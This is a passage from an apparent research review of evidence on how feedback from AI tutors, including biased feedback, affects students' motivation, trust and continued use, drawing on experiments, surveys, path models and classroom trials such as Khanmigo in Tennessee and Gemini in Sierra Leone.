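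There is limited evidence that students discount praise from a computer. In Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, students who got praise reported slightly lower motivation than those who didn't (47.3 compared with 49.1, on a scale from 8 to 56), whoever they thought had written it. Students' complaints about computer praise come from focus groups that the researchers held two weeks later and reported in *I really need feedback to learn* (2009). Only eight of the 49 participants had received praise credited to a computer. They called it "too generic", "dry" and "meaningless", and assumed that everyone had got the same. One student who received praise from the instructor said she felt that he really knew her and that she wanted to do even better.

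But the two messages had different wording. The instructor's version used the student's first name and an exclamation mark, and urged the student to make the essay "really great". The computer's version left out the name and said "the data indicate" room for improvement. Students may have disliked the dry writing rather than the computer. Today's AI tutors can use a name and write warmly, so their praise might work better. But praise that didn't fit sometimes failed even when it came from a human. One student who got a mark of 77 and no detailed comments called the praise "sugar coating".

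### Criticism that could be prejudice

A student who knows that people hold a low opinion of their group can explain a critical comment in two ways. The work may need improving, or the critic may expect little from people like them. Psychologists call this attributional ambiguity. A student who decides the critic is prejudiced has a reason to ignore the comment, so the work doesn't improve, and the next criticism looks like further prejudice.

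*The mentor's dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999) examined how Black and White undergraduates responded to detailed, mostly negative feedback from a White reviewer on an essay. When the criticism came alone, Black students were more likely than White students to think the reviewer was biased, and they were the least motivated group. When the reviewer added general praise, Black students were still somewhat more likely than White students to suspect bias. This difference disappeared when the reviewer mentioned high standards and said that the student could meet them. In a second experiment, mentioning high standards without that assurance also removed the difference in suspicion, but Black students remained less motivated than White students.

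These results concern what students said about their motivation, whereas Yeager and colleagues measured whether students rewrote their work. In a suburban American middle school where nearly all the teachers were White, 44 seventh-graders, half Black and half White, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers commented as usual, and the researchers attached a note in the teacher's handwriting. The note gave one of two reasons for the comments, either "so that you'll have feedback on your paper" or "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The teachers didn't know which student got which note.

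That year, students could choose whether to revise. The next year, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 new students, whose teachers required a revision and scored it out of 15. The table shows the results, adjusted for gender, teacher and the first draft's score.

| | Neutral note | High-standards note |
|---|---|---|
| Black students who revised, first year | 17% | 71% |
| White students who revised, first year | 62% | 87% |
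| Black students' revised essays, second year | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| White students' revised essays, second year | 11.3 | 12.2 |

The 71% and 17% figures depend heavily on the adjustment. The unadjusted shares were 64% and 27%, or 7 and 3 students out of 11. If the note had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five. The second year's result is stronger because independent markers who didn't know the students' race also gave higher scores to essays by Black students who had received the high-standards note. The note's effect did not differ significantly between Black and White students in either year, so the evidence that the note helps students in general is stronger than the evidence that it helps Black students more.

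Yeager and colleagues also surveyed the students' trust in school. In the second year, among Black students who received the neutral note, those who trusted the school less wrote much weaker revisions (the correlation between trust and revision quality was 0.79). Among those who received the high-standards note, the correlation was 0.06. Over the year, trust among the more mistrustful Black students fell by an estimated 0.93 points on a six-point scale if they received the neutral note, and did not change significantly if they received the high-standards note. These results are consistent with a cycle of mistrust, but only 20 Black students completed the surveys.

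Students may not suspect a machine of prejudice in the way they might suspect a teacher. One focus group participant preferred the computer because "I know there wouldn't be any bias". Lipnevich and Smith cite a 1988 workplace experiment by Earley, in which people trusted feedback from a computer more than identical feedback from a supervisor. An AI tutor might therefore provoke less suspicion than a teacher, at least until a student learns that such systems can be biased.

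It is also unclear whether an AI tutor could deliver the high-standards message convincingly. Yeager and colleagues included only students with average grades of B or C, because the note might have seemed insincere to weaker students and out of place to stronger ones. Students would have good reason to doubt the same note from software they had just started using.

### Stereotype threat and its replications

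Stereotype threat is the related but separate idea that fear of being judged by a negative stereotype lowers a person's performance. Tomeh (2022) describes the original experiment, which Steele and Aronson published in 1995. They gave Black and White students questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for entry to graduate school. They told some students that the questions tested verbal ability, and told others that the questions were a problem-solving task that did not measure ability. After adjustment for earlier SAT scores, Black students did worse when they believed the questions tested ability. Because the scores were adjusted, the result doesn't mean that removing the threat would close the gap in raw scores.

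The evidence for stereotype threat has weakened as studies have grown. Stoevenbelt and colleagues' *Registered Replication Report* (2026) repeated a 2005 experiment on women's mathematics scores in several laboratories, with a large sample and a plan fixed in advance. The predicted effect did not appear, according to *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* (2026), a commentary on the report. Shewach and colleagues combined many earlier experiments and found negligible to small effects, according to PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date*. They accept that stereotype threat exists but doubt that it systematically lowers scores on ability tests that matter to the people taking them.

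The evidence on race is less settled. Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, cites a newer meta-analysis in which the effect of stereotype threat has faded for women's mathematics but not for Black people's performance on intellectual tasks. Murphy argues that the threat depends on which stereotypes are current, so it can shrink as attitudes improve. But Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect at a historically Black university, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a White man, though students there may feel less threatened than Black students elsewhere. *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations* (Forscher, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) is a plan for a large test at many sites, but no results seem to have been published.

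These failures count most against the idea that an AI tutor could lower a girl's mathematics score just by reminding her of her gender. They count less against the idea that students mistrust criticism, which concerns how they use feedback rather than how well they do on a test. But the classroom samples in the mistrust experiments are small, and Cohen co-wrote both papers, so a large repeat by an independent team would be valuable.

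### Errors that make the tool not worth the effort

A student can give up on a tool without thinking about prejudice. Each time the tool makes a mistake, the student has to repeat or correct something, and eventually the help may not be worth the trouble.

In the worked case of the child with an accent, the recogniser rejected about 22% of the words she read correctly. Suppose she reads 50 words and misreads 5. The tutor would mark those 5 wrong, along with about 10 of the 45 she read correctly, so two out of every three corrections would be false. She could sensibly stop paying attention to corrections, but she would then miss the ones she needs.

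University students in the focus groups did something similar. Of the eight who received both a mark and comments from the supposed computer, seven felt that some suggestions did not apply to their essay. One said some were "weird so I figured I'd ignore them". In the main experiment, students rated the computer's comments as less accurate than the instructor's (5.33 compared with 5.95), although the two sets were equivalent. Yet their essays improved about as much with either. Slightly lower trust did not stop them using good comments, at least for a single essay that counted towards a course.

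The closest evidence from a current kind of AI tutor comes from the Korean writing lessons, in which weaker students expressed more confusion and annoyance. But the students used the tool in class, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped using it given the choice.

### How small losses add up

Even a modest difference in the share of students who return each week can add up to the loss of most of a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of one group and 85% of another return each week. After n weeks, the shares still using the tutor are 0.95ⁿ and 0.85ⁿ, which is 77% and 44% after five weeks, and 60% and 20% after ten. A much smaller difference would have less effect. If 94% of the second group returned each week, 54% would remain after ten weeks, compared with 60% of the first group. The calculation also assumes a constant rate of loss, and real students may be more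 likely to leave in the first few weeks.

When students from one group leave, the tutor can become less accurate for those in the group who stay. Suppose a developer regularly refits a practice program to recent answers, using one slip rate for everyone. Two groups start out equal in size, with true slip rates of 0.1 and 0.3, so the fitted rate is roughly the average, 0.2, which is wrong by 0.1 for both groups. If the group with the higher slip rate is the one that returns at 85%, it will supply only about a quarter of the answers after ten weeks. The fitted rate then falls to about 0.15, which is wrong by 0.15 for that group and by only 0.05 for the other.

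The average error across the remaining students falls from 0.1 to 0.075. A developer who monitored only this average would think the program was improving, even though it was getting worse for the students who were leaving.

This loop does not occur in every system. A developer can break it by giving both groups equal weight or by estimating a separate slip rate for each student. Most of the text used to train an LLM tutor's model is unrelated to the tutor's students, so the model changes little at first when some of them leave. Their departure does leave fewer of their conversations for later testing and training. The students who stay may also be unrepresentative of their group. If the children whose speech a recogniser transcribes least accurately leave first, the remaining recordings will overstate its accuracy for their group.

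The Eedi records are consistent with such a loop, since poorer pupils answered fewer questions and received less accurate predictions. But the records don't show that inaccurate predictions caused those pupils to answer fewer questions, and nobody appears to have tracked the whole loop in a tutoring product.

### When warmer feedback keeps students going

Unequal feedback could also have the opposite effect, with students who get more praise staying longer. *Good or Bad News First* (Kinne, 2023) reports a field experiment that gave university students one positive and one negative comment on their exam practice, in random order. Those who read the positive comment first were more motivated to study, because criticism lowered motivation only when it came first. The order had no significant effect on exam results.

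Praise may help most after a disappointment. In Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, students who saw their first mark scored 79.3 on the revised essay if they also got praise and 77.7 if they didn't. Among students who saw no mark, those who got praise scored slightly lower (79.1 compared with 79.8). Lipnevich and Smith also cite a 2006 experiment by Mishra in which praise from a computer improved people's motivation and mood. Age may matter too. In Corpus and Lepper's second study, of 76 preschool children, every kind of praise raised motivation in both girls and boys, so young children using a reading tutor may welcome praise that a university student would dismiss.

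Educators disagree about what this means for AI feedback. According to The Hechinger Report, many value teaching that acknowledges a student's identity because it can increase engagement. But Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, worried after hearing the essay results that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

Encouragement can accompany criticism. In the second year of the experiment by Yeager and colleagues, students who received the high-standards note made an average of 5.5 of the changes their teachers had suggested, compared with 2.2 for the other students. The increase was significant for both Black and White students. Their teachers had written the criticism before the researchers added either note.

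## Does experience of bias lower trust in AI and the wish to keep using it?

Biased output can lower people's trust in an AI system, but the evidence that it usually does is weak. The closest experiment found no overall effect, and it used generated pictures, not tutoring. Surveys link students' ratings of fairness to their trust in AI and their plans to keep using it, but they can't show which causes which. No study seems to have shown students that an AI tutor treated them worse than others and then measured whether they trusted it less or stopped using it.

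### What one student can see

A student usually sees only her own feedback from an AI tutor. She could compare it with a classmate's, but their essays would differ, so the difference in comments might be fair.

People can miss bias even when they are shown evidence of it. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments in which 769 people assessed a prototype AI system for recognising facial expressions. Some participants saw sample training pictures in which the happy faces were White and the sad faces were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants did not notice any bias, and they typically began to notice it only when the system made visibly more mistakes with Black faces. Black participants were more likely than White participants to notice the skewed pictures, mainly when the sad faces were Black.

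A child who notices that the tutor gets her words wrong can recognise this as bias only if she also finds out that it makes fewer mistakes with her classmates. This is easier to find out in a classroom than alone at home.

Many students are unsure whether they have experienced bias. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, Talukdar and Salmani (2026) surveyed 100 students at Mount Royal University in Canada. Most (89%) agreed that AI can be biased. Asked whether they had experienced it themselves, 41% said yes, 37% were unsure and 17% said no. Only 3% said an AI had treated them differently because of their accent, but 28% were unsure. One student who had never mentioned race asked ChatGPT about acne and received a reply beginning "As you are a Black male with acne problems". Students can detect this kind of bias on their own because the model's guess appears in the reply.

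Bias is easier to find when users can compare outputs. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) gave 17 teenagers a tool that showed the outputs for different prompts side by side. One 13-year-old compared "African American person in the neighborhood" with "White American person in the neighborhood" and worried that children would grow up thinking some groups have better houses. The researchers agreed that harm was present in 19 of the teenagers' 20 reports. The teenagers had already had a lesson on AI and guidance on what to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would spot bias in their own homework feedback.

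### An experiment with biased pictures

*Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether seeing bias lowers trust. In August 2024, 437 American adults read a short essay about either gender bias in generative AI or the technology in general. They then picked two of six occupations, such as surgeon and engineer, and used a mock app to generate four pictures of each. Some participants saw only men, while the others saw two men and two women in each set. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in generative AI and their intention to use it.

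Participants who saw only pictures of men rated their trust 0.08 points lower on a five-point scale, about a tenth of the standard deviation of 0.82 points. Chance could easily produce this difference. Neither the essay alone nor social norms alone changed the effect of the pictures. The researchers had measured social norms beforehand by asking whether people around the participant approved of generative AI.

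The researchers found an effect only when they considered the essay and the norms together. The table shows the estimated change in trust from seeing only men, in points on the five-point scale.

| Approval of AI among people around the participant | Read the general essay | Read the essay about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1 out of 5) | +0.36 | −0.49 |
| Middle (3 out of 5) | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Highest (5 out of 5) | −0.45 | +0.33 |

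Only the fall of 0.45 is statistically significant at the 5% level, though the fall of 0.49 comes close. A fall of 0.45 is a moderate effect, a little over half a standard deviation, but it applies to people who strongly agreed that those around them approved of AI. The average approval score was 3.06, with a standard deviation of 1.05, so few participants can have scored 5. For a typical participant, the biased pictures made almost no difference, with or without a warning.

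One explanation is that people who hear only good things about AI expect it to be fair and are shocked by biased pictures, while people who have been warned are not surprised. This is plausible, but Guo and colleagues had predicted that trust would fall overall, that a warning would make the fall larger and that social approval would make it smaller. None of these predictions held. The pattern in the table came from a question they had left open, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

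The evidence on intention is weaker still. For unwarned participants with the highest approval score, lower trust was estimated to reduce intention to use AI by 0.10 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.01, so it just includes zero. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured trust and intention at the same time, so willingness to use AI may have influenced trust rather than the reverse.

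The trust questions may have made an effect harder to find. In one, participants said whether they agreed that they "cannot always rely on Generative AI", and anyone who knows that it makes mistakes might agree. Trust averaged only 2.08 out of 5, so it had limited room to fall. The questions also covered generative AI in general, and eight pictures from one unfamiliar app give people little reason to change their opinion of the technology as a whole.

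The experiment also differs from tutoring because the pictures did not affect anyone's marks or learning, and the app did not treat the participants themselves unfairly. Some women may have felt excluded by pictures of only male surgeons, but the main analysis does not test whether women reacted more strongly than men. A student who gets worse help has more at stake, so her trust might fall further if she noticed.

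Two other experiments give similarly mixed results. Chen and Sundar's *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* tested whether trustworthy-looking training data would persuade people to trust a system that made racially biased predictions. Penn State reports that signs of bias lowered some aspects of trust while others stayed high. De Zoeten and Ernst's *Exploring Trust in Explainable AI Systems* (2025) asked 188 people, mostly students, about a mock AI that judged whether two strangers should travel together. Trust and perceived fairness did not differ significantly between participants who saw two women assessed and those who saw two men, even among female participants. But the system didn't treat women worse, so the experiment shows only that people did not assume it would.

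### What students say about trust

In the Canadian survey, 19% of students trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and 10% found it acceptable for AI to grade video interviews. Talukdar and Salmani's central finding is that average agreement was 57 percentage points higher for three statements about bias than for four statements like these. This gap is hard to interpret because the two averages come from different questions. A student might reject AI interviews because they seem impersonal and still be happy to get homework help from a chatbot, and 79% of the students did use AI for schoolwork.

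The survey does not establish a gender difference either. Women were more often concerned that training data underrepresent minorities (75%, compared with 47% of men) and were less satisfied with a set of ChatGPT stories about people's jobs. However, the survey compared men and women on 16 questions, and about one of those comparisons would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The smallest p-value was 0.004, which narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.003 (0.05/16) set by a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Only 28 of the students were women, so the survey could also have missed a real difference. More importantly for the link between bias and trust, the published results compare men with women, not students who had experienced bias with students who had not.

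Gender differences in trust also vary between countries. Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 computing students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan, repeating an American survey in which women tended to trust AI more than men did. In Saudi Arabia, women's trust averaged 2.54 out of 5 and men's 3.42. The gaps in Kuwait (3.07 and 3.35) and Jordan (3.20 and 3.28) were smaller and not statistically significant.

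Alkhamees and colleagues suggest that the Saudi gap comes from teaching men and women separately, which may give women less contact with the technology industry. The survey can't test this, because the three countries differ in many other ways. Language may also play a part, since Saudi women reported more difficulty with English when using AI than Saudi men did (3.72 compared with 3.12 out of 5). If the tools work less well for students with weaker English, lower trust could be a sensible response to unequal quality, but the survey did not measure how well the tools worked for each student.

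Although these women had low trust in AI, all but one of the 44 had used it. They expressed less preference for using it than the men did. Similarly, *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), which surveyed 293 cybersecurity students about an AI tutor they had used during a semester, found much lower ratings for trust than for usefulness. Only 41% agreed that they could trust the tutor's information. Students who had more conversations that the researchers classed as proactive trusted the tutor less, but having more of these conversations was not significantly linked to ratings of usefulness. The questions were about the tutor in general, not about bias, but the answers suggest that a student can distrust a tutor and still find it worth using.

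Talukdar and Salmani summarise a study by Chen and colleagues in which people with minority opinions or less education had less positive conversations with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, but may have learned more from them. Even if people learn more, a worse experience could discourage them from coming back.

### How path models work

Many surveys of whether people intend to keep using a technology use a path model, a diagram whose arrows represent the supposed influence of one attitude on another. For example, students might rate an AI tutor's fairness, their trust in it and their intention to keep using it. The researcher draws arrows from fairness to trust and from trust to intention, and software estimates a number for each arrow.

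In an invented example, the arrow from fairness to trust is labelled 0.30, which means that students who rate fairness one standard deviation higher tend to rate trust 0.30 standard deviations higher. If the arrow from trust to intention is labelled 0.40, the indirect effect of fairness on intention is 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.12 standard deviations. If intention has a standard deviation of 1.1 points on a five-point scale, a student who finds the tutor one standard deviation fairer would score about 0.13 points higher on intention.

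The calculation assumes that seeing a tutor as fair leads students to trust it, and that trust leads them to plan to keep using it. The data can't confirm that the effects run in this direction. Students who plan to keep using a tutor may come to trust it, and then judge it to be fair because they trust it. A model with the arrows reversed would have the same values, 0.40 and 0.30, and would fit the answers equally well.

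A general liking for the tutor could also produce all the links between perceived fairness, trust and intention to keep using it. If liking correlates at 0.7 with each of the three ratings, and the ratings don't influence each other, every pair of ratings will correlate at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). A path model would then estimate the effect of fairness on trust at 0.49 and the effect of trust on intention, after allowing for fairness, at 0.33. The estimated indirect effect of fairness on intention through trust would be 0.16, even though making the tutor seem fairer would change neither trust nor intention.

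### Fairness and intention in Vietnam

Lee, Lai and colleagues, in *Trust, Usefulness, and Satisfaction in ChatGPT Adoption*, applied such a model to answers from 359 Vietnamese university students. They combined ratings of ChatGPT's fairness, accountability and transparency into one score and found a path coefficient of 0.574 from this score to trust. They sometimes attribute this number to fairness alone, but the model has no separate path for fairness.

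The model also has no direct path from trust to intention. Trust leads to satisfaction, both directly (0.258) and by making ChatGPT seem more useful (0.506 × 0.477, or 0.241), and satisfaction leads to intention (0.577). Multiplying the coefficients along the whole route from the combined score to intention gives 0.574 × (0.258 + 0.241) × 0.577, or about 0.17. Taken at face value, students who rated ChatGPT one standard deviation better on the combined score would score about 0.17 standard deviations higher on intention to keep using it.

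Lee and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is the most powerful determinant of intention, but it is the only attitude their model links directly to intention. In the raw answers, intention correlated slightly more strongly with trust (0.63) and usefulness (0.64) than with satisfaction (0.58).

The arrows also fail to explain much of the pattern in the data. Together they imply a correlation of about 0.23 between the combined fairness score and intention, but the actual correlation was 0.61. A standard measure of such mismatches was 0.131 for the model, above the limit of 0.08 that the paper cites. The paper calls the fit satisfactory based on a different figure, 0.038, from a version of the model that lets every attitude correlate freely with every other. Students who rate ChatGPT as fair, accountable and transparent do tend to plan to keep using it, but the data don't support the model's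 explanation of why.

General liking might account for much of the link. In a check for this kind of problem, a single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the students' answers. Lee and colleagues treat anything below 50% as acceptable, but 47% is still a large share for one factor.

The survey was open only to students who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, and was aimed at those actively using it for their studies. It therefore excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT, found it unfair and gave up within days, so it may have missed the people whose trust fell most.

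Stated intentions also may not reliably predict later behaviour. In this survey, students who used ChatGPT for more than two hours a week scored 5.19 out of 7 on intention to continue, and lighter users scored 5.23. Both groups may have answered sincerely, since someone can plan to keep using a tool for ten minutes a week, but their scores don't reflect how much more one group used it than the other. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe students' perceptions, not ChatGPT's actual fairness, and recommend combining questionnaires with records of behaviour.

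Another path model, in *Determinants of Continuance Intention Toward Generative AI for Learning and Skill Development*, found a link in the opposite direction. In its survey, which had 230 valid responses, people who perceived more algorithmic bias had a higher intention to keep using AI. The paper suggests that users had adapted to the limitations they had noticed. It seems at least as likely that the link arose because people who use AI a lot and plan to continue have had more chances to notice bias.

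### When AI seems less judgemental than people

A student who distrusts an AI tutor may still prefer it to asking a person. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 132 Australian university students videos of systems that offer help during a lesson, some of which monitored students' attention or emotions. The students preferred hints from the system over help that a teacher initiated, partly because they wanted control over their learning and feared embarrassment in front of others. When they ranked six ethical concerns about such systems, fairness came fifth, behind autonomy, privacy, transparency and accuracy. However, they judged imagined systems, and might have ranked fairness higher if one had served them badly.

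Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, tested whether the label "AI" changes students' experience of a tutor. Each of 27 computing students had two text-chat sessions, one with a tutor labelled "human" and one with a tutor labelled "AI", in varying order. The same person tutored both sessions, following the same guidelines. After the tenth student, the researchers hid the labels from the tutor so that knowing them would not affect the tutoring.

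Students gave the "human" tutor higher median scores for sense of connection (19 compared with 16, out of 24) and enjoyment (11 compared with 10, out of 12), but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. They felt equally competent with both tutors. In interviews, 11 students doubted that an AI could offer real connection or care, but five felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human". One said that with an AI "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge".

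The students also seemed to forgive mistakes under either label, but for different reasons. One explained an error by the "AI" as a lapse of memory, and another excused the "human" because people make mistakes. These are only two cases, and none of the mistakes involved bias. Vu and colleagues also didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several students thought the "human" sounded like an AI, so the study may have missed a real difference in how students respond to humans and AI.

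*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) found that it mattered whether learners believed their feedback came from a human or an AI. In the experiment, 148 adults took an online lesson in making pictures with code, and an AI model wrote all the feedback. The researchers told 50 of them that it came from a human teaching assistant. The others knew it came from an AI and received it after either five seconds or a minute, with the longer delay matching that of the "human" feedback.

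Of the 50 people told that a human had written their feedback, 23 did not believe it. The other 27 spent more time on the lesson than people who got equally slow feedback labelled as AI. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The 23 who did not believe the label spent 0.70 standard deviations less time than people whose feedback was labelled as AI, and they wrote simpler code. The two differences in time are similar in size and opposite in direction, so the human label may have made little difference on average.

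Morris and Maes suggest that people who suspect deception withdraw their effort. But they measured belief in the label only after the lesson, so people who had lost interest may have been more likely to doubt it. Those who doubted the label did not differ noticeably from those who believed it in coding experience or earlier use of AI, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Whether students who suspect bias would react the same way is unknown.

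Earlier studies have found conflicting results on whether people trust AI or human feedback more. Vu and colleagues describe experiments by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which people found the source of feedback more trustworthy when it was labelled as AI. In another experiment, by Abendschein and colleagues, people rated a grader presented as human as more competent and trustworthy than one presented as AI. In a survey by Henderson and colleagues, university students found both AI and teacher feedback helpful but trusted their teachers' feedback much more.

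Averages like these may hide how students who expect prejudice from people respond. A student who thinks a teacher looks down on her group has a good reason to try a computer, like the focus group participant who trusted it to be free of bias. No study seems to have tested whether such students are more willing than others to use an AI tutor, or whether they would keep using one that turned out to be biased. They might keep using it because it still seems fairer than the teacher. But if they chose it for its impartiality, they could lose more trust in it after discovering bias than students who never expected it to be fair.

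## Who uses AI tutors, who stops, and is bias the reason?

More than half of American teenagers say they have used chatbots for schoolwork, but students usually make little use of the AI tutors their schools provide. Use and learning gains sometimes differ between groups, most clearly between students with different levels of prior attainment. No trial seems to have measured both biased replies and later use in the same students, so nobody can yet say whether bias causes any of these gaps.

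### What students say about their use

Most figures on students' use of AI come from surveys, which count general chatbots as well as tutors. In a Pew survey published in February 2026, 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*. In 2024, 26% said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, but the newer question covered every chatbot, so some of the increase may come from the wording. *Teenagers' reading skills fall to record low* reports that 46% of students across OECD countries in the PISA 2025 study of 15-year-olds said they used chatbots for learning at least once a week.

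The best-known gap in AI use is between men and women in general, not male and female students. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) describes a synthesis of 76 sources from more than 100 countries by Katelyn Cranney, Solène Delecourt and Rembrand Koning. Among about 319,000 respondents, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, and the gap did not seem to be closing on its own.

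There are signs that the gap between men's and women's use of chatbots is narrowing in the United States. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 44% of men and 44% of women had used ChatGPT, and that women's use of chatbots had risen more steeply than men's since 2024. Men were still more likely to use Gemini (29% compared with 20%) and Copilot (22% compared with 13%).

Whether the gap in AI use between men and women is narrowing also depends on how one measures it. Suppose use rises from 20% to 60% among men and from 14% to 52% among women. Men go from being 43% more likely than women to use AI to only 15% more likely, but the gap grows from 6 percentage points to 8.

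The gender gap in AI use may already be small among American high school students. College Board, which runs the SAT, surveyed them between June 2024 and June 2025 and found only small gender differences in frequent use of generative AI for schoolwork, but sizeable differences by race and socioeconomic status. These findings all concern reported use, mostly of general chatbots. No one seems to have published several years of usage records for an AI tutor broken down by gender, so it is unknown whether any gap in recorded use is closing.

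### What the records show

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools. They followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with its tutor, Khanmigo, in daily mathematics sessions for students who had fallen behind. The other grades kept their usual sessions, often with other practice software but without a conversational tutor.

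Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. Earlier research would predict roughly the same gain from Khan Academy practice without any AI, which may be because many students used the AI tutor, Khanmigo, infrequently. Of 563 students with matched records in the second year, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only 33% of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A tenth of students messaged it in fewer than 4% of those sessions, and another tenth in at least half.

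Even these figures overstate how much tutoring took place. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. The researchers paraphrased one student as demanding the answer because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again".

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically. The share of sessions with a message did not detectably change, so having to click to open the chat was probably not what kept students from using it.

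Younger children used a reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in two school districts with 355 children in total, more than 80% of them economically disadvantaged. The researchers randomly assigned the children to use the tutor alone or in a small group with a person who encouraged them but did not teach reading.

Of the children assigned to work alone, only 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used the tutor. Including those who never logged on, they averaged about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the provider recommended 30. The human helpers added roughly one minute a week in the first district, which was just short of statistically significant, and four in the second. Children with a helper read 71–80% more stories, but they were not clearly more likely to log on at all,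 and their reading scores did not improve.

Use depended heavily on the school. In the second district, children working alone averaged 18.3 minutes a week at one school and 3.2 at the other. The first average is uncertain because it comes from only 13 children, but the nearly sixfold difference suggests that timetables and supervision matter a great deal.

Voluntary use at universities can also be light. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from an AI tutor built into a commercial course platform, covering 11,406 student enrolments in 200 classes at ten institutions. The researchers had picked institutions and classes with especially high adoption, yet the median student had only five conversations in a semester. About a tenth of all conversations were "shallow", with a lot of copying and pasting, and students who used the tutor this way tended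 to keep doing so.

Students at the three highly selective institutions were more likely to engage deeply. The logs contain no individual demographic data, so they can't show whether women, poorer students or second-language speakers used the tutor differently. Selectivity is a weak proxy for income, because selective universities also differ in student attainment and teaching.

Use was much higher when teachers built the tutor into their lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini, run by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classrooms were asked to use Gemini in two of the four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, with students sharing a device in pairs. According to attendance records, 69% of students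 reached the requested 12 hours, and classrooms averaged about 15. Teachers described great enthusiasm, but a student's hours mainly reflect the teacher's plans and the student's attendance. They don't show who would have chosen to use the tutor, or which student in each pair was reading and typing.

These records provide more evidence about low use than about students who start and then stop, and a decline in use is easy to misread. In Tennessee, the average number of Khanmigo chats fell from 2.3 a week in autumn 2025 to 1.5 the next spring. Much of this decline came from students who left the remedial sessions once their scores were high enough, because the researchers still counted them. Among students who remained in the sessions, the average stayed at about 2.6.

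### Which groups gained more or less

Oreopoulos and Low had demographic records but did not publish Khanmigo use by group. They and the researchers in Sierra Leone did compare how much different groups learned. The table shows the difference in benefit between groups in standard deviations, where a plus sign means the group named first gained more. The approximate 95% ranges come from the published standard errors or intervals.

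| Trial and comparison | Difference in benefit | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee: girls and boys | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.06 |
| Tennessee: Black and other students | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 |
| Tennessee: Hispanic and other students | 0.00 | −0.05 to +0.04 |
| Tennessee: students eligible for free or cheaper meals and others | +0.01 | −0.03 to +0.04 |
| Tennessee: special education and other students | 0.00 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
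| Tennessee: each standard deviation of earlier mathematics score | +0.01 | −0.07 to +0.09 |
| Sierra Leone: girls and boys | +0.08 | −0.10 to +0.27 |
| Sierra Leone: each standard deviation of earlier mathematics score | +0.20 | +0.07 to +0.32 |
| Sierra Leone: each standard deviation of earlier reading score | −0.03 | −0.15 to +0.09 |

The differences between groups in the Tennessee trial look small, but the average benefit was also small, at 0.04 standard deviations per term. The ranges are consistent with Black students having gained nothing or almost twice as much as other students. A trial would need roughly nine times as much data to have a good chance of detecting a gap half the size of the average benefit. The Tennessee trial can rule out large differences between groups, but not differences that would matter relative to such a small benefit. It has no results by first language.

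In Sierra Leone, the average gain was larger, at 0.26 standard deviations. Students who started one standard deviation above the average in mathematics gained about 0.45, while those who started one below gained about 0.06. Girls gained slightly more than boys, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial report gives no results by first language or income.

The widening gap is an unequal effect, but nothing in the data links it to biased replies. Poor reading is one possible cause, because 11 teachers in the focus groups said that students' weak reading or writing was an obstacle. Yet students' earlier reading scores made no clear difference to how much they benefited. Nine teachers said they paired stronger students with weaker ones on a shared device, which may have hidden the effect of poor reading because the stronger reader could have read for both.

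In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. They randomly chose which instructors' classes got a GPT-4o study assistant that drew on course materials. Among classes taking the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation on the course website 0.90 standard deviations lower.

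Participation here means contributions to discussions, assignments and quizzes on the website, so the drop does not mean that students stopped using the AI tutor. They may have used the tutor instead of other course activities. Students who used it were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions.

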